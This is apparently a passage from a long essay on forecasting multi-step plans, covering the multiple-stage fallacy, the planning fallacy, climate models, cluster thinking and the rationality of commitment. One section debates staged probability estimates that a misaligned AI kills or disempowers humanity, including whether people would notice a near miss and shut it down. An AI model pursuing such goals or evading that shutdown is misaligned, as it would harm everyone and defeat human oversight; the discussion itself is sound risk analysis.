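Silver himself gave a different explanation. According to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, Silver said the biggest problem was that the early figures were "subjective odds" expressed as percentages, with no statistical model behind them. There was little data for building a model, since the present nomination process dates only from 1972.

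### The case for splitting a forecast into steps

Yudkowsky's advice was never to reason this way. His worst example was a staged estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative routes because he found only one that was at all likely. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine being in a world where several surprising things have already happened, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also admitted that his first version had included so many kinds of "other" failure that together they came to 75 percent.

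A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum explained why, for cryonics, it is so hard to estimate the chance of a later step given that the earlier ones succeeded. On Kaufman's figures, the freezing and storage had only about a 3 percent chance of going well. If both went well, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make somebody likelier to develop the technology for revival.

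Kaufman argues that splitting a large, uncertain question makes people think through the steps. He notes that businesses routinely use this method to predict what share of potential customers will get through each stage of a sale, and that it works much better there than guessing the total. Another forum reader quoted a commenter on Kaufman's Facebook page who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and recalled that the best forecasters there used the method constantly. But the business example supports the method only for repeated processes. A company can count how many of the people who reached one stage went on to the next, so its figures are conditional from the start, whereas nobody has such counts for a plan that people will try once.

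The experimental evidence is also mixed. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Splitting made estimates much more accurate for five of six large, unfamiliar numbers. Direct guesses of the yearly number of car accidents in the United States were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and split estimates by a factor of less than 2. But splitting was less accurate than direct guessing for three of four small numbers. For bank failures in one year, it raised the typical error from a factor of about 10 to about 20.

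MacGregor and Armstrong expect splitting an estimate into parts to help when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts are not all in the same direction. Their experiments concerned quantities rather than probabilities, but a forecaster who sets the probability of every stage too low, as Yudkowsky complains, fails the last condition.

People who argue from many alternative paths can make the reverse mistake. Suppose someone lists ten independent ways a project might succeed and is unwilling to put any of them below 10 percent. They will estimate at least a 65 percent chance that one or more works. If the true chance of each is 2 percent, the answer should be 18 percent. Such arguments often contain no numbers, only the claim that many paths lead to the same outcome, and those paths may share a step. The many routes by which Yudkowsky and Soares think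 a superintelligence could kill everyone all begin with an AI whose goals lead it to do so, and adding more routes after that point does not make the first step more likely.

### A five-stage estimate of AI catastrophe

In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, estimated a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) kills or disempowers everyone. He listed five ways humanity might escape this and estimated the probability of each, assuming the others had failed.

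| Way of escape | Chance that it works | Chance of catastrophe still left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better safety methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see a near miss and shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AIs are unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

Max Harms, who works at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that this is the multiple-stage fallacy. He says the two escapes through safe training could be one stage with a 91 percent chance of working. Merging them leaves the total unchanged, but it lets us check whether Adelstein would have said 91 percent if asked once whether developers would succeed. If he had said 80 percent, the total would be 5.8 percent. Harms also objects that Adelstein uses the same evidence in both stages. Adelstein supports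 the third stage partly by pointing out that developers can shape an AI's drives through rewards, although that stage assumes such training has already failed. This objection is sound, because evidence already counted in one stage shouldn't be counted again in the next.

Harms then argues that a near miss can save people only if the AI is frightening and people notice, unite to stop it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80 percent each, these five conditions give a chance of about a third, well short of Adelstein's 60 percent. But Harms is multiplying steps in the way he criticizes, this time to lower the chance of rescue, and a world that had already united and won might well be much more than 80 percent likely to enforce a ban. If one nonetheless accepts both the one-third figure and the 80 percent for safe training, the estimate of catastrophe rises to about 10 percent,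 four times Adelstein's number but still far from the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

In a defence that Harms quotes, Adelstein says that he does condition on the failure of the other stages, and that people also err by forgetting to multiply. He thinks Silver's case was different because a candidate who passes the first few stages will very probably pass the rest. Harms would prefer two stages: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether things go well if someone does. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in a longer staged analysis called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), warns that using more premises tends to lower the result, but using very few can hide how many things must go right. He also treats his own figure as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could occur without all of his premises being true. Adelstein's 2.6 percent is also a lower bound, because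 it leaves out catastrophes that people cause by deliberately misusing AI, which he puts at 8 percent.

Staged estimates do have the practical advantage that a person can revise them piece by piece. Robins's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe rose from 3.38 to 17.42 percent in just over a year, and *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) shows which parts of the estimate changed. Robins had become more doubtful that intelligence brings moral goodness, but more hopeful that people would spot a dangerous AI and stop it.

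### Checking a staged estimate

A forecaster can catch most of these errors by working through six checks.

1. Define the end state and the date, and write down a direct estimate before listing any stages. Use the record of similar attempts if there is one.
2. Remove every stage that the goal could do without. Add the other paths to the goal, and note which steps they share.
3. Take the stages in order. For each one, suppose that the earlier stages have succeeded, ask what would best explain that success, and only then estimate.
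4. Merge neighbouring stages and estimate them as one, then split a stage and estimate its parts. If the total changes a lot, the number of stages is driving the answer.
5. Apply the same method to the rival outcomes. The probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another, and of which one must happen, have to add up to 1.
6. Allow for the possibility that the list itself is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on small risks with enormous stakes, such as the risk that a particle collider destroys the Earth, gives the method: multiply the chance that the argument is flawed by the chance of the event in that case, and add the result to the rest.

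Suppose the estimate based on the listed stages is 2 percent. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that the list is badly wrong, in which case the event has a 20 percent chance of happening. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 2 percent + 0.1 × 20 percent, or 3.8 percent. If the estimate from the stages were one in a million, the total would still be about 2 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the list is wrong.

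## How exact can a long plan's numbers be?

*False precision* is stating an estimate more exactly than the evidence allows, and it gets much worse as plans get longer. If a government judges that each step of a ten-step plan has an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, multiplying gives the whole plan a 10.7 percent chance. But if the evidence shows only that each step's chance lies somewhere between 70 and 90 percent, the plan's chance could be anywhere from about 3 to 35 percent.

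### How errors grow with the number of steps

If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, all ten succeed about 3 percent of the time. If each step's chance is 90 percent, all ten succeed about 35 percent of the time, or twelve times as often.

The range is that wide only if the planner has misjudged every step in the same direction. Suppose instead that each step is equally likely to have a true chance of 70 or 90 percent, whatever the other steps are like. About five of the ten will then be the better kind, give or take 1.6, and the plan's chance will usually lie between 7 and 15 percent. Steps that the planner overrated partly offset steps that the planner underrated. What remains grows only with the square root of the number of steps, like the chance variation in a long run of coin flips, whereas an error that all the steps share grows with the number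 itself. (Because the chances multiply, it is the logarithm of the error that grows in this way.)

| Steps | High estimate ÷ low estimate, independent errors (typical) | High estimate ÷ low estimate, same error in every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 150 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 23,000 |

For a long plan, knowing whether the planner tends towards optimism or pessimism is more useful than refining the estimate for any one step.

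### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky coined the term *planning fallacy* for people's confidence that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. Those who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average, and took 55.5. When the students were asked for a date assuming everything went as badly as it could, the average answer was 48.6 days, and fewer than half had finished by their own worst-case date.

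In another experiment, students said their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were about plans for doing the work and 3 percent were about what might go wrong.

Large public projects can also finish later and cost more than planned. In 1957 planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Famous disasters like this one don't show how large overruns usually are. Buehler and colleagues also note that the promoters of such projects may understate costs on purpose to win approval, whereas the students were no less optimistic when they knew researchers would check their predictions.

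### Forecasting from similar projects

*Reference class forecasting* predicts a project's outcome from the outcomes of similar ones. A supervisor who knows that last year's students took 55 days from this stage would tell this year's student to expect 55, however good the student's plan looks. The online essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking an experienced outsider, or asking how long similar projects took and ignoring what is special about the present one.

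Buehler and colleagues tested a mild version of this on 123 students who had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment. Students who got no special instructions predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. Students who first recalled how they had done on similar assignments were about as optimistic, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and describe how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

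The third group's individual forecasts were no more accurate, though. They missed by 1.9 days on average, against 1.8 for students without instructions, but they were now as likely to be too late as too early. This balance hardly matters for one assignment but would matter a great deal for a long plan. If a project consisted of 100 such assignments in a row, the uninstructed students' bias of 1.3 days per assignment would make it 130 days late. The third group's bias of 0.1 days would make it 10 days late, and chance errors, if independent, would typically add or subtract about 20 days.

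A forecast based only on past experience can also be too pessimistic. The students said they usually finished about one day before a deadline, but this time they finished nearly four days before. Outside observers likewise overestimated how long other people would take. For a goal that nobody has reached, a planner has only loose comparisons to choose from. A government trying to eliminate a disease could look at past vaccination campaigns or past attempts at elimination, and these may suggest very different odds.

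### Climate models and the price of carbon

Climate economists forecast over a century or more using *integrated assessment models*, computer models that link the economy, greenhouse gas emissions and temperature. *A Review of Criticisms of Integrated Assessment Models and Proposed Approaches* (2019) distinguishes two kinds. The simple kind weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. The larger kind represents energy and land use in detail and usually searches for the cheapest way to meet a temperature target.

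The United States government has used the simple kind to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, calls the models "close to useless" for this purpose and says they create an illusion of knowledge and precision. William Nordhaus, the economist who built one of the first such models, estimated the cost at $11 a ton. Nicholas Stern's review for the British government implied more than $200. The main reason for the gap was the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an economist marks down future costs and benefits. At 5 percent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as 76 cents today, and at 1 percent it counts as $37. Economists do not agree on the right rate, so Pindyck concludes that the choice of rate more or less determines the estimate.

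Pindyck also objects to the *damage function*, the equation that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of income. Nordhaus's version divides income by 1 plus a term that grows with the temperature rise and another that grows with its square. No theory or data would rule out using a cube instead of the square. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a squared and a cubed version both give a 3 percent loss at 3 °C of warming. At 7 °C, the squared version gives a 14 percent loss and the cubed version 28 percent. We couldn't tell from experience of mild warming which version was right, and Pindyck thinks catastrophic warming should drive policy.

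Some modellers respond by running the model thousands of times with values drawn at random from a probability distribution. Pindyck answers that nobody knows the right distributions either. He found that three plausible distributions of future warming, with the same average and variance, gave very different estimates of how much it is worth paying to prevent that warming.

Pindyck would instead ask experts for a few catastrophic outcomes and their probabilities, and estimate how far emissions must fall to avoid them. In his example, income 50 years from now might fall by 10, 30 or 50 percent, with probabilities of 20, 10 and 5 percent, for an expected loss of 7.5 percent. Dividing the present value of avoiding that loss by the required cut in emissions gives a cost per ton. These probabilities are guesses too, and the result still depends on the discount rate, as he acknowledges, but this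 method lets a minister see every guess.

*The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (Metcalf and Stock, 2015), from the same journal symposium, defends the official figure as a process that yields updated estimates rather than a single number. Pindyck himself lists another argument for the models, that experts who give an opinion already have some model in mind, so it is better to write it down. This is a good argument for a model whose users state its limits, but it does not justify quoting an official American estimate of $33 a ton without saying that it rests on a 3 percent discount rate that the officials never claimed was correct.

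### Pathways that depend on carbon removal

Critics of the larger models object instead to the paths they produce. Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, examined 76 scenarios with at least a 66 percent chance of keeping warming below 2 °C. In many of them, people remove about as much carbon dioxide from the air as the 600 to 1,200 billion tons they are allowed to emit between 2016 and the peak in temperature. Most of the removal comes from growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. The crops would typically need one to two times the area of India, and in 2016 only one large demonstration plant existed.

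Anderson and Peters explain that modellers often assume perfect knowledge of future technologies and give less weight to later costs. Suppose that avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide today costs $50, and removing a ton 50 years from now will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the future removal counts as only $17, so it is cheaper to put off the cut. At 1 percent it counts as $122, so it is cheaper to cut today. The discount rate sets the price of carbon in the simple models, and it also helps determine which path comes out cheapest in the larger ones. Anderson and Peters would continue research on removal but plan emission cuts as if it will not work at scale, because if it fails, poor and vulnerable communities will suffer most.

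Workman, Darch and colleagues (2021) add in *Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty* that the modellers publish point estimates after only limited tests of how the results change with the assumptions. Workman and colleagues think the deeper mistake is treating one "optimal" path as a target for policy, and would rather compare how policies perform across many futures.

The 2019 review gives the modellers' side. They have published comparisons of their models and many of their input assumptions, and have improved how the models represent electricity grids and new technologies. The review also says that limiting warming to 1.5 °C makes some carbon removal virtually unavoidable. Critics who reject removal call for much faster emissions cuts instead, but without a model they cannot work out what replacing removal with those cuts would cost. The review concludes that analysts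 should keep the models and supplement them with other methods.

That seems right for comparing paths, but it doesn't show that any of the paths can be taken. The review reports that modellers distinguish between a path that satisfies a model's technical and economic limits and one that is politically and socially possible. Models can also be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. One set of scenarios assumed that large solar plants would cost $3,500 per kilowatt in 2020, but the typical cost was already nearer $1,000 by the time of the review.

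Adding detail does not solve the problem. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, imagine a model in which each uncertain quantity is equally likely to turn out low, central or high. With ten independent quantities, the chance that all of them turn out central is about 1 in 59,000, so the "central" projection describes a very unusual future. With 250, the chance is about even that at least one will fall more than three standard deviations from its expected value. They acknowledge that real uncertainties are often correlated or make little difference to the result. But leaving a quantity out of the model does not make the future more certain, because the uncertainty is in the energy system itself.

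### Why forecasters still use numbers

The gap between $11 and $200 is also a reason to use numbers. Economists could trace it to the discount rate because both sides had written down the rate they used. If one side had called the damage "modest" and the other "grave", it would have been much harder to find the assumption that divided them.

With numbers, others can also correct for a forecaster's bias. The thesis students' predictions were far too early but correlated strongly with the actual times (0.77), so a supervisor who knew the usual overrun could have adjusted them into useful forecasts. Forecasters who give probabilities also build a record that others can score, as Tetlock and colleagues did for forecasts of nuclear proliferation.

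Scoring is much harder for the probability of human extinction. Critics object that such figures are guesses presented as measurements. Robins gave the probability of AI catastrophe as 17.42 percent, to two decimal places, although the estimate had risen about fivefold in just over a year. Defenders can reply that anyone who decides how much to spend on preventing extinction has already treated its probability as high or low, so it is better to state the figure openly. Both points are fair. Readers can learn from the reasons listed for an estimate, but not from its decimal places. Nobody could score the final forecast after an extinction, so forecasters who want a track record must also predict nearer events on which they disagree.

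### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the American charity evaluator, proposed another way to limit the damage from a bad number. He describes *sequence thinking* as combining one's best guesses in a single chain of reasoning and accepting the conclusion. *Cluster thinking* looks at a decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions, with a limit on how much any uncertain perspective can count.

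He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker might halve the vaccine charity's estimated benefit twice, to allow for optimism and poor management. For the space charity, they might cut the estimate by 95 percent for uncertainty, 75 percent for management, 80 percent because experts prefer the vaccines, and another 95 percent for a weaker track record. These cuts leave 1/8,000 of the space charity's original estimate, against 1/4 of the vaccine charity's. The space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher than the vaccine charity's, and a guess about the value of colonising space can easily be that high.

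A cluster thinker counts the space charity's calculation as one point in its favour. The vaccine charity's more reliable calculation, the experts' opinion and the track record all favour vaccines, so the cluster thinker chooses the vaccine charity. Under this approach, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times better.

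Karnofsky's main reason is that one badly wrong estimate can ruin the result of a whole chain. The economist Robin Hanson assigned probabilities of 50 to 80 percent to each of ten propositions in favour of signing up for cryonics. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, their product is tens of thousands of times too high. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and do not let one outlier dominate.

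The method has drawbacks, some of which he describes himself. Cluster thinkers find it hard to explain their conclusions, and they tend to side with conventional opinion even when it is wrong. The limit on each argument is also a judgment, and if one option really is 100,000 times better, the limit will hide it. Combining perspectives reduces error only if they can be wrong separately, so three experts who all rely on the same model are closer to one perspective than to three.

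Karnofsky therefore uses both methods. He prefers cluster thinking for the final choice and sequence thinking for investigating a question, because people can discuss and correct each link in the sequence. He reports that GiveWell's cost estimates probably helped more by making its staff clarify and debate their views than by showing which top charities were the most cost-effective.

### What to give instead of a single figure

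A range reflects uncertainty better than a single figure, and it is often enough for a decision. Suppose the ten-step plan would be worth 1,000 units and the goal is out of reach without it. With a 3 to 35 percent chance of success, the plan's expected value is about 30 to 350 units. The government should go ahead if the plan costs 20 units and should not if it costs 400, whatever the exact chance within that range. Narrowing the range is worthwhile only if the cost is between about 30 and 350. But people tend to make their ranges too narrow. More than half of the thesis students had not finished by the date they gave as their worst case.

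When the range does not settle the matter, the planner can run a sensitivity test, changing one assumption at a time and reporting which changes would reverse the decision. For the price of carbon, the discount rate would come first in that report. The planner should also change all the step probabilities together, since an error common to every step does the most harm.

Sometimes a decision needs only a ranking of the options. GiveWell rates charities on several criteria, roughly from poor to excellent, and prefers those that do well on more than one. A bias that affects all the options may leave their order unchanged, as it largely did with the students, since those who predicted later dates generally finished later. Relying on the order is less safe when the plans differ in length. Suppose a five-step plan is worth 1,000 units and a ten-step plan 2,000. If each step has an 80 percent chance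 of success, the short plan is better, with an expected value of 328 units against 215. At 90 percent per step, the long plan is better, with 697 against 590.

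## Is it rational to commit to an end before the means are known?

People often commit to a goal before they know how to reach it. They decide to become doctors before they know where they will train, or to emigrate before they have found a job abroad. Philosophers of action have asked when such a commitment is reasonable, how long the plan may stay incomplete, and how much confidence in success the commitment permits.

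### Plans with gaps

Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for settling on an end in advance. Deliberation takes time, so people who left every choice until it arose would often have to choose in a hurry. People also need to fit their own plans together and coordinate with other people. Bratman's example is his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. He has not yet decided how to get to the airport, but his wife can already arrange to meet him.

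Plans of this kind are *partial*. They leave a problem to solve, and their settled parts rule out some of the solutions. Bratman also intends to see an old friend on Sunday afternoon, so he cannot take the afternoon limousine. He can still take a cab or a bus after the visit, and he compares them for speed, convenience and cost. He calls the way earlier intentions rule out options a *filter of admissibility*. The filter saves effort, but one of the excluded options may turn out to be better than the plan.

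The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report", which nobody has a reason to follow once the view behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this understates how stable intentions need to be. Someone on the way to the theatre might learn of a concert that would be slightly better. Reconsidering takes time and may upset other arrangements, so it is worthwhile only if the likely improvement outweighs these drawbacks. People can't calculate this every time, so they rely on habits, which Bratman considers reasonable if they serve the person well enough in the long run. A person can therefore be reasonable in carrying out a plan that they would have dropped on reflection.

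This argument is weaker for large goals, because a few days of review take little time compared with decades of effort. According to Morton and Paul, in a paper discussed below, Bratman himself favours occasional reconsideration when the stakes are high and people can deliberate calmly and without much effort.

### When a missing path becomes irrational

Under Bratman's demand for *means-end coherence*, a plan may have gaps, but a person must fill it in at least as far as he or she believes is *now* required to carry it out. Bratman also demands consistency, which makes it irrational to intend something while believing it to be impossible.

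Suppose Ana decides in March to attend her sister's wedding on an island abroad on 20 June. She could fly, but the flights sell out by about 1 June. She could go by train and ferry, but she would have to ask for time off by 5 June. A cousin could drive her, but needs an answer by 15 June. In March, Ana can rationally intend to go without having chosen among these options. If 15 June comes and she has made no other arrangements, her plan is incoherent if she still intends to go but won't accept the lift. She can repair it by accepting or by deciding not to go. If she lets the day pass and knows of no other way to get there, she can no longer rationally intend to go.

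Some steps have earlier deadlines. If Ana needs a passport and the office takes six weeks, she must apply by early May, whichever way she travels. In general, the latest date to start a step is the date of the goal minus the time needed for that step and all the steps after it. A government that wants to eliminate a disease in 30 years, and expects to need 15 years to develop a vaccine and 10 to give it to everyone, must begin the research within 5 years. It can wait until much later to decide how to reach remote villages.

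The same calculation shows that people may have to act sooner when they don't know the path. If the research might take anywhere from 10 to 20 years, a government that wants to be safe must start now. If it doesn't know what to research, looking for a method is itself a step, and probably the most urgent one. People can therefore leave later steps open and still be coherent, but they can't do nothing. Someone who doubts that any path exists can commit only to the search, and decide about the goal when the results are in.

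Critics object that a decision can't create a reason out of nothing. If someone foolishly resolves to ruin a rival, the resolution does not give that person a reason to find the means. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny have argued that separate requirements of coherence are a myth, and that people need only respond to their reasons for and against each act. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, Bratman replies that people normally have a reason to govern their own lives, and that meeting these requirements helps them do so. The objection does show that coherence is a modest standard. It requires people at some point to find the means or give up the end, but they can meet it by pursuing a bad end efficiently.

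### Whether belief may run ahead of the evidence

A commitment is easier to keep if one believes it will succeed, and some philosophers have thought this a reason to believe. In his 1895 address *Is Life Worth Living?*, the American psychologist and philosopher William James imagines a climber who can escape from a dangerous position only by a terrible leap. Trusting that he can make it will steady his feet, while doubt will make him hesitate, lose his nerve and fall.

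Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man facing a dangerous jump has an 80 percent chance of landing safely if he is confident and a 40 percent chance if he is not. Either estimate would be accurate if he believed it, so his evidence gives him no reason to prefer one. He may as well believe the one that makes him more likely to survive.

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford had taken the opposite position in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), arguing that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. In his example, a shipowner suspects that an old ship is unsafe, but talks himself out of his doubts and sincerely comes to trust it. The ship sinks and the passengers die. Clifford holds the owner guilty of their deaths, and says he would have been no less guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had.

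The climber's confidence improves his jump, but the shipowner's confidence did not make his ship any safer. Most steps towards a distant public goal are more like the shipowner's case. A minister's confidence in a vaccine does not affect whether it works, though it may attract more money and volunteers. The shipowner also risked other people's lives, while the climber risked only his own.

James's argument is therefore sound but narrow. It also assumes that the leap is the only escape. If the climber could wait for a rescue party with a 60 percent chance of arriving in time, a confident leap would still be better. But if confidence raised his chance of making the leap only from 40 to 50 percent, he should wait, and being sure of success could lead him to leap and die.

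Clifford's rule governs belief and leaves action open. People can have good reason to support a project that they expect to fail, so for distant goals this limit matters more than the usual complaint that the rule demands too much. Peter van Inwagen reports in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* that various philosophers have argued that following the rule strictly leads to endless requests for evidence, eventually including evidence that our senses are reliable.

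### Acting without waiting for more evidence

The American philosopher Lara Buchak separates faith from belief in a similar way. In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (2012), she defines faith as a willingness to take a risk on a claim without first looking for more evidence. Suppose Ann and Erin are both 90 percent sure that Dan can keep a secret. Ann tells him her secret. Erin asks someone else about Dan before telling him hers. They start with the same evidence and both confide in Dan, but only Ann acts on faith.

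Buchak assigns a value of 10 to telling Dan the secret if he keeps it, 0 to telling him if he does not, and 1 to staying silent. Telling him is therefore better if the chance that he will keep it is above 10 percent. Buchak's first condition for rational faith is that one's credence must already be high enough to justify the act, as a credence above 10 percent does here. In *Lara Buchak replies* (2013), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, she says that people should not manufacture high credences that their evidence does not support.

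Her other conditions concern the value of waiting. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if the evidence might change the decision. Refusing to look can still be rational if looking has a drawback. If Ann is 90 percent confident that Dan is discreet, telling him at once is worth 9. Waiting for a perfect test of his discretion would be worth 9.1 if the delay did no harm, because she would avoid telling him in the one case in ten where he is indiscreet. If the delay lowers the value of telling him by more than about 0.11, or about 1 percent of the prize, she should not wait even for perfect evidence. At 50 percent confidence, she should wait unless the delay lowers that value by more than 1, or 10 percent of the prize.

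Real evidence is rarely perfect, which strengthens the case for acting. To lower Ann's confidence from 90 percent to below 10 percent, a report that Dan gossips would have to be more than 81 times as likely if he were indiscreet as if he were not. Weaker evidence would not change her decision, so she has no reason to pay for it. Buchak also argues that people who care especially about bad outcomes may rationally refuse inconclusive evidence even when it is free, since it might mislead them. This claim depends on Buchak's theory of risk, and anyone who simply maximises expected value will reject it.

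*Faith and Steadfastness in the Face of Counter-evidence* (Buchak 2017) extends the account to people who stay committed after contrary evidence arrives. Buchak argues that their commitment lets them complete long, risky projects they would otherwise abandon. Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul object that people starting such projects often can't foresee the risks or the opportunities they will have to give up, so they can't allow for them in advance. A runner who avoids races for fear of discouragement will also never learn what to improve. Buchak can answer the point about the runner, because in her account a faithful person may look for evidence for other purposes, such as deciding how to train. She has no such answer to the objection about foresight, which is strongest where the path is unknown.

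### Persisting after setbacks

In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) offer an alternative that does not require ignoring evidence. They argue that people often give up on hard goals because they lose confidence, not because they are too weak to resist temptation. Graduate students who leave after several rejected papers may have taken the rejections as evidence that they will never succeed. People with grit lose confidence less easily when they face the same evidence.

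Morton and Paul explain this resilience with an *evidential threshold*, the amount of evidence a person requires before changing a belief. They think rational people can set the threshold at somewhat different levels, and that commitment to a goal is a good reason to raise it. A student who has not chosen a subject may drop English after one disastrous grade. Once committed to physics, the same student should need much more than one bad exam to conclude that physics is hopeless. The student still takes the exam into account by studying differently and remembering the result in case more bad ones follow.

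Suppose a novelist thinks her book is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each literary agent has a 20 percent chance of accepting a strong book and a 2 percent chance of accepting a weak one. After 5 rejections, the chance that the book is strong is 27 percent, and after 20 it is 2 percent. Morton and Paul might excuse her for remaining hopeful after 5, especially since nobody knows these odds exactly. They would not excuse her after 20, since they rule out delusion even when it is useful. Requiring more evidence before giving up hope can't rescue a goal that was already hopeless, because the old evidence still counts.

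The main dispute is over whether the same evidence can rationally support different beliefs. Philosophers who deny this will say that the novelist should lower her confidence a little after every rejection, whatever she has committed to. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises the related difficulty of reconciling how people deliberate before and after they commit. The student who drops English after one bad grade would have carried on if the grade had come a week after choosing the subject, although it would have been the same evidence of ability. Morton and Paul can reply that only the committed student has something to lose by despairing too early. Critics can still ask why this should affect an estimate of success, since it is a reason for finding perseverance useful.

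Morton and Paul also limit their advice to people who could recover from failing. A student with little money who persists with a course and fails it may lose a grant and have to leave college, and so may do better to watch for early signs of trouble. The evidence for the benefits of grit is uncertain too. People who score highly on grit tests more often complete the first summer of training at West Point, the American military academy, but Morton and Paul cite a later meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies and cast doubt on how large such effects are.

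### Near goals and if-then plans

Psychologists have tested what helps people carry out a commitment. Bandura and Schunk (1981), in *Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest Through Proximal Self-Motivation*, gave children who were poor at subtraction, and uninterested in it, seven sessions to work through 42 pages of exercises. They suggested that some children complete six pages each session and that others finish all 42 by the end, and gave a third group no goal. Children with the near goals learned quickly and became more confident and more interested in arithmetic. The distant goal had no detectable effect, although it required the same amount of work. But the researchers had already written the 42 pages, whereas someone who does not know the path has to guess which near goals lead towards the distant one.

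Other researchers have studied *implementation intentions*, plans that link a situation to a response: "If I finish breakfast, then I will write for an hour." *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which would put the average person with a plan ahead of about 74 percent of people without one. A 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer covers 642 tests. The Behavioral Scientist gives its average effect as 0.36 overall, 0.27 for what people did, and an estimated 0.15 after correcting for publication bias. An effect of 0.15 would put the average person with a plan ahead of only about 56 percent of people without one.

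The form of the plan also matters. According to Silicon Canals, a 2025 review by Gollwitzer and Sheeran reports an average effect of 0.43 for if-then plans and 0.29 for plans written as a schedule. In the newest meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, Breitwieser and colleagues (2026) combined 42 studies with 12,957 participants and found that if-then plans had a small-to-medium effect. Omnicuris, a medical education site, notes that the effect was weaker for health goals, which often depend on long-term habits.

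These plans help people do something they already know how to do. They can't help them find an unknown path, but people can also use the if-then form to decide in advance when to stop.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who have committed to a failing course often put more into it, which psychologists call *escalation of commitment*. GLOBIS Insights' *Faced with a bad decision, how do you quit* recounts that Barry Staw introduced the idea in 1976. In his experiment, business students allocated research money among a company's divisions. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it more money than students whose division someone else had chosen.

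People persist partly because they have already spent money. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found that past spending had a large effect on people's willingness to continue, especially with information technology projects. In four experiments, Feldman and Wong found that people were also more inclined to escalate their commitment when continuing was presented as action and stopping as inaction, with an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. A politician who calls ending a programme "doing nothing" may therefore make it harder to end.

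Continuing after a loss can still be the right choice. Suppose a government has spent 80 units on a vaccine that would be worth 200, and needs to spend 30 more to finish. The 80 already spent should not affect the decision, which depends on the remaining cost and the remaining chance of success. If that chance is 10 percent, the expected benefit is 20 and the government should stop. If it is 50 percent, the expected benefit is 100 and the government should continue, even though the whole project, at a cost of 110, would not have been worth starting at those odds.

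A *stopping rule* is a condition, set before the work begins, under which a person will give up. For example, if an acceptance is worth 30 times the effort of one submission, the novelist should keep submitting as long as the next agent's chance of accepting the book is above 1 in 30.

| Rejections so far | Chance that the book is strong | Chance that the next agent accepts | Strong books abandoned by stopping here |
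|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 6.8% | 33% |
| 10 | 12% | 4.1% | 11% |
| 13 | 7% | 3.2% | 5% |
| 20 | 2% | 2.3% | 1% |

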